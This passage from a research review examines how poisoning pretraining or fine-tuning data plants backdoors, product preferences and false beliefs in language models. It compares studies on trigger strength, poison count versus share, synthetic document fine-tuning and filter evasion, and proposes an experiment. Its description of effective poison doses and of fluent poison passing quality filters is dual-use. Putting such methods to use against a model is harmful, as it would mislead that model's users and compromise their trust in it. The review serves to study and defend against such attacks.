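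The 250-document result prompted Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, to ask how strong, or conspicuous, a trigger must be when poison makes up a fraction π of the data. For a model with fixed features, the necessary strength is proportional to π^(−1/2). Their second model is a single artificial neuron that can also respond to the square of a feature, and they set that feature to the one that best detects the trigger. For this model, the necessary strength is proportional only to π^(−1/4). If the poisoned fraction fell to a twentieth of its original value, the trigger would have to be about 4.5 times as strong for the first model and 2.1 times as strong for the second.

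Modern networks learn their own features, so feature learning may partly explain why dilution protects them so poorly. But Seddik and Seddik's analysis does not predict that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. They assume unlimited data, so their equations include the fraction of documents that are poisoned but not the number, and a trigger of fixed strength still loses effect as that fraction falls.

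### Where the counting model needs correcting

The closest direct test of k/(k + m) uses mathematics problems. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on corpora containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one his error generator could produce. With one, two or four random errors for each correct solution, the formula predicts shares of 50, 33.3 and 20 per cent. A model with 86 million parameters gave 56.3, 44.9 and 36.1 per cent.

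The models preferred the correct solutions more often than their share of the data would predict because the errors were random. When Krestnikov replaced the random errors with one false rule, applied consistently and as often as the correct one, the models preferred the correct solution in only about half of comparisons. When the false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, the models preferred it in 72 per cent of comparisons, and at 80 per cent they preferred it in 90 per cent. These percentages count how often the false solution was the more probable of a pair, so they can't be compared directly with k/(k + m), but they rise with the false rule's share, as that formula predicts. The models preferred the correct rule somewhat more often when the false rule was constructed differently in one case, and Krestnikov cannot say why.

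The experiments used tiny models and arithmetic rather than political writing, so the percentages will not carry over. If the pattern does, a model would give the view in a consistent set of essays a probability roughly equal to their share of the writing on the topic, whether or not the view was right. The probability might be somewhat higher if the opposing essays contradicted one another.

Krestnikov kept the style of the competing solutions the same, but sources on the web differ in style, and models favour some styles over others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with equal numbers of texts on each side. The model preferred newspaper style to novel style in 63.9 per cent of tests, and correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5 per cent. In a separate set of models, the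 preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

Li and colleagues also attached the names of invented newspapers to some biographies and made one group of newspapers agree with most of the other text. The model learned to favour that group's claims, even about people for whom each side had only one text. This would probably reduce the influence of an essayist whose opinions are unusual on every subject, but it might help one who writes conventionally about most things and disagrees with the majority only about parking.

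Unequal weighting multiplies k or m by some factor. In the 300-million-document example, if each of the essayist's pieces counted double, the planted response would rise from 7.7 to 14.3 per cent, and if each counted half, it would fall to 4 per cent. For a nonsense trigger, where m is zero, weighting matters only through the model's tendency to continue normally.

The formula also treats contexts as independent, whereas a language model applies what it learns in one context to similar ones. Suppose 1,000 documents about walkable towns never mention parking rules but affect what the model says about those rules. If the documents lean the essayist's way and count in full, her position rises to 29.4 per cent. If they lean the other way, it falls to 5.9 per cent. Generalisation can strengthen or weaken the effect of ordinary prose, depending on which way related text leans. It mostly weakens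 the effect of a rare trigger, because the model carries its normal behaviour over to the unfamiliar phrase. But related text without the trigger can also strengthen the triggered behaviour, as clean examples did for a conditional persona in *Homeopathic Learning*.

The effect of model size is easier to predict. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so *a* is smaller for them in the repaired formula. Cutting *a* from 100 to 10 would raise the result for 250 documents with a rare trigger from 71 to 96 per cent. For the disputed question in the larger corpus, the same cut would raise it only from 7.5 to 7.7 per cent, because a model that learns quickly from the essays also learns quickly from the 3,000 documents that oppose them.

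### A solvable theory of poisoning damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, offer a more exact treatment of how clean and poisoned examples compete, but they study a different kind of harm. They do not measure whether a backdoor works. Their measure is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1,

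which shows how much worse the model has become at predicting ordinary writing. A successful backdoor leaves this nearly unchanged, and so might thousands of fluent essays that altered a model's opinions.

In the researchers' own pretraining runs, the damage followed an approximate power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison share and the exponent a was not a whole number. This is surprising because theory predicts an exponent of 2 if the loss is smooth. Training on clean data brings the model to a minimum of the loss, and a small share of poison moves it away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, the loss increases with the square of that distance, so halving the poison should quarter the damage.

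To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues construct a simplified, exactly solvable model. It has P separate numbers to learn, which they call coordinates, and D training examples, each carrying information about only one coordinate. With two examples per coordinate and a poison share of 1 per cent, about 98 per cent of coordinates receive no poison. In each of the others, the poisoned example is typically accompanied by about two clean ones, too few to outweigh it. With 10,000 examples per coordinate and the same poison share, almost every coordinate receives about 100 poisoned examples and 9,900 clean ones, so the poison moves each coordinate only slightly.

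The clean examples also vary greatly in size, and rare large ones carry much of the information. The chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner limits the influence of any one example by imposing a ceiling. A high ceiling preserves more information from the large clean examples but also gives poison more influence, and the best ceiling depends on how much poison there is. With the best ceiling, the damage is proportional to

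ε^(q/(q + 2)) when each coordinate has few examples, and

ε^(2 − 2/q) when each has a very large number.

For q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 in the sparse case and 100 in the ample case. The researchers take the same limits in a different order for each case. For the sparse case, they hold the number of examples per coordinate fixed while the poison share shrinks towards zero, and for the ample case, they let that number grow without bound before shrinking the share. The sparse case is more fragile when q is above about 1.24, and the ample case is more fragile below that.

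The sparse case works like a rare trigger, in that a few poisoned examples prevail because there is hardly any clean data to oppose them. The ample case resembles a widely discussed subject, where the poisoned share of the data matters. But the theory does not derive the constant-count result. It assumes that poison is spread at random over all the coordinates, whereas a backdoor attacker puts it all in one place where there is no other data. Under the theory, a fixed number of poisoned examples would do less average damage in both cases as the dataset grows, because their share would shrink.

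Halder and colleagues are also cautious about applying the exponents to language models. Doing so assumes that limited training time caps influence. It also relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss, which they support with numerical evidence from a 168-million-parameter model. They expect the law to fail at very small poison shares and call for experiments there. Their runs used larger shares than backdoor studies do, so a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions are well below the range they tested.

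### An experiment that separates count from share

An experiment could settle the matter by holding the planted documents fixed and varying the amounts of contrary and unrelated text independently. Researchers might plant 250 essays on an invented dispute, so that they control all the text about it, and add between zero and 25,000 essays on the other side. They would remove an equal amount of unrelated text to keep the corpus the same size. In other runs, they would add only unrelated text and let the corpus grow. Finally, they could double the number of essays on both sides while keeping the size of the corpus constant.

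The three possible explanations predict different results for how often the model gives the planted answer:

| What decides the outcome | More unrelated text | More contrary text, same corpus size | Both sides doubled, same corpus size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison count | No change | No change | Rises |
| Share of the whole corpus | Falls | No change | Rises |
| Share of text on the subject | No change | Falls | No change |

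Under the simple counting model, the planted answer would have a probability of 50 per cent with 250 contrary essays, 9.1 per cent with 2,500 and 1 per cent with 25,000.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Souly et al. and Wei et al. varied unrelated text, but neither varied contrary text independently. Krestnikov varied contrary text but not the amount of unrelated text. *Homeopathic Learning* comes closest because it compared two kinds of added clean data. Neither kind contained the trigger, however, so neither contradicted the planted response in the context where the trigger appears.

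Several details could spoil the comparison. The two sides would need to match in style and spelling, given Li and colleagues' results. The planted essays should appear throughout training, because Wei and colleagues found that models can forget text they are no longer trained on. A larger corpus also means more training steps, so some runs should repeat the smaller corpus until the number of steps is equal. *Homeopathic Learning* included a similar check, training on poison alone for as many steps as its largest mixture. Model size should stay fixed at first, because differences in size could mask dilution. With four amounts of contrary text, four of unrelated text and three random seeds, the main grid would take 48 training runs, fewer than the 72 in the 250-document experiment.

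## A preference planted without a trigger

A year before the 250-document study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tried to give language models a preference that would affect any user who asked about the subject, and also planted three backdoors. They describe their work as the first test of whether an attacker can compromise a language model through its pretraining data, which also makes it the first to compare such attacks with and without a trigger.

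### Three backdoors for comparison

The models followed the design of OLMo, an open language model, in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and gave them preference training on the same data. They assumed an attacker would know nothing about these later stages, so the poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five existing assistants, none of which matched the format of the finished models.

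The gibberish backdoor worked best. After all the post-training, poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger and behaved like clean models otherwise. A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. In all but the smallest model, it extracted more text than a hand-written request did from a clean model.

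The third backdoor, a jailbreak meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not make the finished models measurably less safe. In the 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues say that safety training overwrote the backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) withdraw that explanation in the final version, because the models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training and often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. The result is therefore weak evidence that post-training removes what a model has learned from its corpus. The models may never have learned the jailbreak, either because they were too weak or because there was too little poisoned data.

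### How the preference attack worked

For the attack without a trigger, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products or companies and 50 factual comparisons. They picked the favoured product in each pair at random, for example Citroen over Renault or Netflix over Amazon Prime Video. Every planted factual claim was false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.

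OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, each with two opposite answers, one favouring each side. The researchers put 40 of the questions into the training data with the planted answer and kept the other 10 for testing. In one planted exchange, a user asks whether Citroen or Renault has the better roadside assistance, and the assistant replies that Citroen does. For each test question, the researchers compared the probabilities that the trained model gave to the two answers, and counted the attack as successful if the planted answer was more probable.

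After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, but the effect was much weaker than that of the gibberish backdoor. The scale on Zhang and colleagues' chart of the increases ends at 25 percentage points. They picked the favoured products at random, so a clean model should agree with about half of the planted choices. Even with an increase of 25 points, a poisoned model would still choose the other product in about a quarter of comparisons. The preference attack counts as persistent because Zhang and colleagues apply that term to any attack with a measurable effect after post-training.

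### Scoring one sentence against another

The test counts a planted answer as a full success even if it is barely more probable than its opposite, and the model does not have to give either answer. The samples that Zhang and colleagues print suggest that the bias did sometimes appear in the model's replies. One reply to a user from their 7-billion-parameter model, after post-training, included the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, supported by false areas for both.

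The apparent preference might also be only a learned word order. The published examples of product poison put the favoured name first and the rival after "than", so a model could learn to put Citroen before Renault in such sentences without connecting Citroen with better cars. Asking the model for help choosing a car, without naming a brand, would show whether it acts on the preference, but the paper reports no such test.

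The factual pairs are also hard to interpret because every planted answer was wrong. The model may have learned to get comparisons wrong in general, rather than learning 50 separate false beliefs. The researchers report no test on other factual comparisons, but they found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on standard benchmarks, which is some evidence against a general tendency to err. The product results avoid this problem because the researchers chose the favourites at random.

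The models had also learned less than a commercial model does. They trained on about 5 per cent of OLMo's full dataset, and even the largest scored only 25 per cent on ARC-Challenge, about what guessing would achieve on its mostly four-option science questions. A weakly learned fact is presumably easier to displace, although *Layer of Truth* (2025) finds that continued training on poisoned text can overwrite facts a model has already learned.

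### The budget for each pair

The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues do not state that all 100 pairs shared a training run, but the number of models they planned to release suggests it. They list 105 saved models, from seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. The gibberish attack, tried at four poison shares, accounts for four of the settings, which leaves one for each of the other three attacks. If all the pairs did share a run, each had about 1 million tokens, or 0.001 per cent of the corpus.

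A million tokens is roughly 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document experiment and equals 500 essays of 2,000 tokens each. A determined essayist could write that much about one subject, but the million tokens for each pair had to come from only 40 short exchanges. If an exchange averages 50 tokens, each one must appear 500 times to reach a million. At 100 tokens, each must appear 250 times. Essayists don't publish the same short texts hundreds of times, and the experiment does not show whether a million tokens of varied prose would teach the preference better or worse.

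The preference attack also cannot show whether the amount of poison or its share of the training text matters, because every model trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many. If the amount of poison determines the outcome, 500 essays' worth is still enough for one pair. If its share of the whole corpus does, the attacker needs 50,000 essays' worth. If its share of the text about Citroen and Renault does, the amount needed depends on how much other people have written about them.

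### Smaller doses

Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest effective dose only with the gibberish attack, because it was the most potent and each pretraining run is expensive. The attack worked about as well at 0.01 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, and was still clearly effective at 0.001 per cent. They did not test whether 0.001 per cent is enough to change a model's opinions.

The dose for each pair in the preference attack was probably also about 0.001 per cent, but the pairs may have reinforced one another. All 100 taught the model to choose a side firmly when asked for a comparison, and a pair trained alone would not have had that reinforcement.

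Graf and colleagues have since tested single pairs at lower doses. They trained separate models on three of the product pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), with poison shares of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per cent. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions and answers by hand, giving reasons such as safety, cost or comfort, and used 40 for training and 20 for testing. Some of the poison looked like a chat, some was labelled only as question and answer, and some had no labels. The poison clearly shifted the models towards the planted answers, both before and after fine-tuning.

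The results give weak evidence on whether the effect depends on the count of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. The models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison share the largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. If only the count mattered, the effect should have grown with model size, but before fine-tuning it stayed roughly constant, particularly at the higher doses. This is consistent with share mattering, but it could also mean that the higher doses had already pushed the effect close to its maximum. Model size also grew along with corpus size, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

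Fine-tuning on clean data removed a larger share of the effect in larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 per cent.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their command-line backdoor, which survived post-training best in their largest model. The trigger may explain the difference. Clean fine-tuning data rarely contains a trigger, but it contains many ordinary questions with balanced, helpful answers, which are the kind that a preference without a trigger affects. The two studies also used different behaviours and training data, and neither tested this explanation. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between model size and the strength of the preference in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

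### What later pretraining runs repeated

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated part of the original study in a pretraining run that included ten experiments. They combined the experiments to save compute, reasoning that small changes aimed at different abilities should not interfere with each other. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

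They used the original researchers' code to plant the prompt-copying backdoor at 0.1 per cent of the corpus and the gibberish backdoor at 0.01 per cent, each with its own trigger. Both worked, but they tested the model straight after pretraining and did not include the jailbreak or preference attack. They list as replicated the general claim that poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data can compromise a model, but their evidence for it comes only from backdoors.

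| Attack | Trigger | Effect after post-training, Zhang and colleagues | Lower poison shares | Repeated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Strong | Effective down to 0.001% | Bordt and Pawelczyk, before post-training |
| Prompt-copying | Yes | Clear, except in the smallest model | Not tried | Bordt and Pawelczyk, before post-training |
| Jailbreak | Yes | None measurable | Not tried | Neither later study |
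| Preference | No | Modest | Tried only by Graf and colleagues | Graf and colleagues, before and after fine-tuning |

Two of the other experiments in the same run planted answers and facts without a trigger, which makes them closer to ordinary writing. In one, Bordt and Pawelczyk added benchmark questions with their correct answers to the corpus. Four copies of a question raised the model's accuracy by about one percentage point compared with questions it had never seen, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. When the questions appeared only in an early part of training, most of the gain later disappeared, although a little remained for questions with 144 copies. These figures are for the exact questions in the training data, which is an easier test than the new questions used in the preference attack.

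In the other experiment, they taught the model about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They began with four texts and used a small OpenAI model to paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm measured the probability that the model being trained gave to the correct answers to questions about the texts. It then added more paraphrases if that probability was below a steadily rising target and fewer if it was above. By the end, the model answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly.

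This took 26 million tokens, even though nothing else in the corpus contradicted the invented facts. That is about 6.5 million tokens for each text, or some 15 times the poison in the 250-document experiment. Fewer might have been enough, because the algorithm aimed for gradual learning and the questions were deliberately specific. Bordt and Pawelczyk also caution that machine-written paraphrases may be less informative than natural text. Even so, the result suggests that a model needs far more text to learn the details of a subject from prose than to learn to produce gibberish after a trigger.

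### From car brands to opinions

The preference attack shows that a planted bias can affect users who don't know a trigger phrase. The effect survived post-training on data the attacker had not seen. It also appeared for facts such as the height of Everest, even though correct statements of them are common on the web.

Poison written as ordinary prose is also more likely than gibberish to get into the training corpus. Zhang and colleagues' documents are fluent English with none of the features that quality filters look for, so they expect such documents to pass most filters. Graf and colleagues examined what happens when developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims about products.

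But most of the questions in the attack were narrow. Very few web pages compare the roadside assistance of Citroen and Renault, so the planted exchanges probably supplied nearly all the direct comparisons in the corpus. If each exchange was 50 tokens long, the attack included 20,000 for every pair. If other writers had contributed 200, the simple counting model from the previous section would put the planted answer at 99 per cent. The essayist in the earlier example, who faced 3,000 opposing documents on parking rules, would need 297,000 pieces to reach the same figure.

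The measured bias was far weaker than 99 per cent, even though little text directly opposed the attackers' claims. Post-training probably removed some of the bias, as it did in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. The wider text about the two companies may also have counteracted the planted answers. Either effect would also work against someone writing on a public controversy, where the model is still post-trained and there is much more opposing text.

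The documents also differed in form from persuasive essays. They showed an assistant giving a user the desired answer, which is almost exactly what the test measured, whereas an essay praising Citroen shows only that its author likes Citroen. Descriptive prose did work for Hu and colleagues, but it described how the model should respond to the trigger. Few essays about cars or parking describe how an AI system should answer questions on the subject.

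A company promoting its own product is in a better position than the essayist. It can publish thousands of pages comparing its printers with a rival's, in the question-and-answer form that customers use. On many of the narrower questions, hardly anyone else will have written anything.

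## Changing a fact the model already knows

A company that writes about its own printers is often filling a gap in what the model knows. Changing an answer that the model has already learned from other people's text is harder. *Layer of Truth* tests whether repetition can change such an answer by further training existing language models on documents that contradict well-known facts. Developers use the same procedure, called continual pretraining, to update a model with newer text.

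### True and false versions of 52 facts

The researchers drew most of their facts from a list of general-knowledge questions that psychologists use to study how repetition makes false statements seem true. They removed vague questions and added others on mathematics, chemistry and translation. They used GPT-5 to generate a believable wrong answer to each question and checked the answers by hand. In the false versions, Marseille is the capital of France, the tiger is the fastest animal and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The documents imitated encyclopaedia entries, news reports, forum posts, social media posts and academic prose.

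To save computing, the team used only 52 of its 212 prepared items. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on corpora that were 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent poison. The rest of each corpus gave the correct versions of the same facts. All the clean text therefore contradicted the poison, whereas in the 250-document experiment nearly all the clean text was unrelated to the poison.

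When 10 per cent of the text was poison, the models gave the planted answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 per cent when half the text was poison, and to more than 55 per cent at the two highest shares, with a peak of about 64 per cent in the largest model. The researchers claim in their abstract that the rate was above 55 per cent for every share from 50 per cent upwards, but their detailed results don't support that for the 50 per cent runs.

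Roughly 25 to 35 per cent of answers matched neither the planted version nor the correct one. Among the rest, the share of planted answers was fairly close to the poison share, as the simple counting model predicts. At a 10 per cent poison share, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8 per cent planted answers and 64 per cent correct ones, so about 11 per cent of the answers that matched either version were planted. At 50 per cent, the same calculation gives between 36 and 51 per cent. Some of the planted answers at the lowest poison share may have been ordinary mistakes, since one model already answered "no" before the poisoning when asked whether hockey players hit a puck.

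### Was it the count or the share?

The final results do not show whether the extra planted answers came from the higher poison share, the larger amount of planted text or the smaller amount of correct text. All the runs were about the same length, so the three changed together. In the 3-billion-parameter model, raising the share from 10 to 50 per cent increased the planted text from about 1.2 million tokens to 6 million and cut the correct text from 10.4 million to 6 million.

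Copies of the model saved during training allow a rougher comparison, because a run with a high poison share has seen as much planted text early in training as a low-share run has seen by the end. The table uses the researchers' measurements of the 3-billion-parameter model. The token totals are calculated from the number of training steps, at 1,024 tokens per step. The last column shows how much higher, on average, the model scored the first token of the correct answer than the first token of the planted answer. A negative number means it scored the planted answer's first token higher.

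| Poison share | Training step | Planted text so far | Correct text so far | Preference for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,310 | 1.2 million tokens | 10.4 million tokens | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 5,825 | 3 million | 3 million | −0.6 |
| 50% | 11,650 | 6 million | 6 million | −1.5 |
| 100% | 1,161 | 1.2 million | None | −4.8 |
| 100% | 11,610 | 11.9 million | None | −7.3 |

The same 1.2 million tokens of planted text reversed the model's average preference when there was no correct text, but not when there was nine times as much correct text. Six million tokens of planted text with an equal amount of correct text also had less effect than the 1.2 million tokens alone. The outcome therefore did not depend only on the number of planted documents.

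This comparison is flawed because the learning rate fell during each run. The early text in the 100 per cent run changed the model about twice as much per token as text spread over a whole run. That difference is probably too small to explain the reversal. A more serious limit is that the corpora contained no unrelated text, so the poison's share of the whole corpus always equalled its share of the text on the subject. Separating the two would take the kind of experiment outlined earlier.

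### Sudden flips

The models' preferences often stayed steady for much of training and then changed quickly. When all the training data was poisoned, they shifted visibly after about 1,000 steps. The researchers give this as 100,000 tokens, but their settings work out to about a million, or 20,000 per fact.

The scoring may account for some of the suddenness. The researchers calculated

log p(correct answer | question) − log p(planted answer | question)

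and counted an answer as poisoned once the result fell below zero. A steady decline would therefore look like a sudden flip on any single question. It would not explain why many questions flipped at about the same time, which suggests that the training has little visible effect until it passes some threshold. The gibberish backdoor behaved similarly, with no measurable effect until the model had trained on 100 or more poisoned documents.

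The new answers also affected what the models wrote next. When the researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter model to explain its answer that helium has atomic number 4, it wrote that helium has four protons. The planted facts carried over only partly to Russian, a language the poison had not used. When questioned in Russian, the models often gave an answer that matched neither the original fact nor the planted one.

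### Forty thousand documents for one claim

A model can repeat a planted answer without using it anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how far implanted claims behave like knowledge from pretraining. They implanted the claims mainly through synthetic document fine-tuning, which Hu and colleagues adapted for their descriptive poison.

The process starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, including the reasons for it and its consequences. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them. For each claim, the researchers produced about 40,000 documents averaging 500 tokens, at a cost of roughly $80. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama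 3.3 70B Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model already trained as an assistant, on the mixture.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and sorted them by how strongly each conflicted with what the model already knew. Some concerned events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were false accounts of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down the LIV tour in 2022. Subtle technical falsehoods included the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible group, which they called "egregious", included the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

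### Three tests of belief depth

The researchers first tested generality, which is whether the model used a claim in tasks that did not mention it. After training a model to believe that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Synthetic document fine-tuning did well on such tasks for every group of claims except the egregious ones, which the models applied less reliably.

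To test whether the implanted beliefs held up, Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and instructed it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a passage containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Most of the beliefs survived, and the fine-tuned models often tried to persuade the opposing model. In Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, more reasoning made little difference. When the researchers put the claim in the model's instructions instead of fine-tuning the model on it, the model used the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged.

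The third test examined the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use these numbers to distinguish true statements from false ones. For most claims outside the egregious group, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original fact as false.

A stricter version of this test gave weaker results. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, then trained probes to find any consistent difference between them. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference need not mean the model disbelieves a claim. Their synthetic documents contained words expressing surprise more often than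 ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference.

### Why claims against basic knowledge stay brittle

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how plausible the model found each of the 24 claims, using the probability it gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation in success between claims on most tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were less informative.

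The counting model suggests a reason, although Slocum and colleagues did not test it. The correct law of gravity appears in school exercises and in accounts of tides, satellites and planetary orbits, and many of its consequences have been written about separately. Forty thousand documents about a false law can cover only some of these contexts. When a question involves one of the others, the language model will draw on text that still supports the true law. A golfer's decision about a tour has few consequences, so the planted documents can cover nearly all of them.

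*Layer of Truth* seems to suggest the opposite, since concrete, familiar facts shifted more than specialised ones. But that study mainly measured which of two short answers a model preferred. The model with the false law of gravity also gave planted answers to direct questions, and its belief failed only under scrutiny.

An opinion on parking rules is more like the golfer's decision than the law of gravity, because it doesn't contradict basic knowledge. That is encouraging for the essayist, but many more people have written about parking than about the golfer's decision. Slocum and colleagues also studied only factual claims, and they say they did not test beliefs about values.

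### How many documents a belief takes

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief in the claims typically began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, the models did well on direct questions about the more plausible claims. Results for the egregious claims kept improving up to 40,000 documents.

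At 2,000 tokens per essay, 1 to 5 million tokens is 500 to 2,500 essays. An author who published one essay a week would need about 10 to 48 years to write that many, and every essay would have to support the same claim. These figures also come from conditions that favour the planted text, because the model trained on little else and the researchers tested it immediately afterwards.

In another set of runs, the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps. This worked about as well for the more plausible claims, but for one egregious claim, using 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced the rate of belief on open-ended questions from 80 to 50 per cent. Repetition can therefore replace some of the different documents, which might help an author whose essays appear on many websites, although developers usually try to remove duplicates.

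Varied documents helped the model absorb a claim more deeply. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, those written from many different prompts worked no better than paraphrases of a single description when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but they worked much better when a task depended on the claim only indirectly. A single essayist is therefore at a disadvantage, because her pieces will probably resemble one another more than textbooks, news reports and manuals do.

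In *Believe It or Not*, stating the claim clearly and consistently helped more than making the documents look real. Citing well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. Li and colleagues did find a preference for newspaper style and reliable-looking sources, but they trained their models on two conflicting accounts, whereas the documents in *Believe It or Not* all agreed. A source's reputation may matter only when another source disputes what it says.

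### A plateau that is not a constant count

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, report a result that at first seems to suggest a small number of documents is enough. To avoid a separate fine-tuning run for every false claim, they trained a single model to accept any claim that appeared inside a special tag in its instructions. Each training document followed a tag containing the claim it supported.

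In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false claims, varying the number of documents for each. They tested the model on 80 other false claims, placing each in the tag. They counted an answer as belief only if the model went along with the claim and did not cite its instructions as the source.

| Documents per training claim | Documents in total | Belief rate on new claims |
|---|---|---|
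| None (original model) | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 0.32 |

In their written summary, Sutradhar and Roger give 0.08 as the rate for one document, but their table lists it as the original model's rate. They conclude that going beyond about 100 documents per claim brought little benefit.

The model had trained on no documents about the claims in the test. It read each claim in its instructions, inside a tag whose contents it had learned in training to treat as true. The number of training documents per claim therefore measures how much practice the model had at following the tag, and the result does not show that 100 documents are enough to implant a belief. In this respect the tag works more like a trigger than like an essay.

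The constant-count result also came from experiments that added clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. Sutradhar and Roger used no clean text in these runs. They added more planted documents and found that each addition had less effect than the last. This levelling-off could occur whether the outcome depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the training data.

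The belief rate on new claims reached a higher maximum when the training documents covered more claims. In separate runs with 100 documents per claim, it reached 0.65 with 100 training claims and 0.86 with 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger also trained comparison models that each believed one particular claim without a tag, and they generated 10,000 documents for each model.

### Swapping documents during pretraining

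All these experiments start from a model that has already been pretrained. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) instead changed part of the pretraining itself. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training text in order, along with copies of the model saved during training. This let them go back to an early point, change some of the documents and repeat the next few hundred steps.

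The researchers first looked for facts that a model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then replaced every document in the preceding stretch of training that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". For all the facts together, this was 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of the documents. The models' accuracy on those facts fell, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The models failed to learn the facts at all only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was up to 44 per cent of the text.

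Adding documents had the opposite effect. For facts the model was about to learn, the researchers found the documents in the next stretch of training that contained both names and moved them earlier. Accuracy on those facts rose, but not to 100 per cent, even though the model would have learned all of them by the end of that stretch. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either experiment.

These results suggest that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on more than the documents that state it. Earlier training probably contributed, and documents that mention only one of the names may have too. Many documents containing both names did not state the fact. Someone trying to change an established answer therefore has to compete with related text as well as text that states the answer directly.

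Nadkarni and colleagues also changed an association that no single document states. Their models were better at working out which person a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype for that person's profession. The researchers found documents that mentioned those professions and swapped the stereotyped pronouns, changing "he" to "she" or the reverse. Repeating that part of training with the edited documents reduced the bias in both sizes of model. This is close to diffuse shaping, but rewriting existing documents removes contrary text as well as adding text on the other side, while an author of new documents can only add text.

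Their experiments do not separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the training data either, because replacing documents within a fixed length of training changes both together. They also covered only short periods early in training and tested the models straight afterwards, so the effects might fade by the end of a full run.

### Concentrated and scattered text

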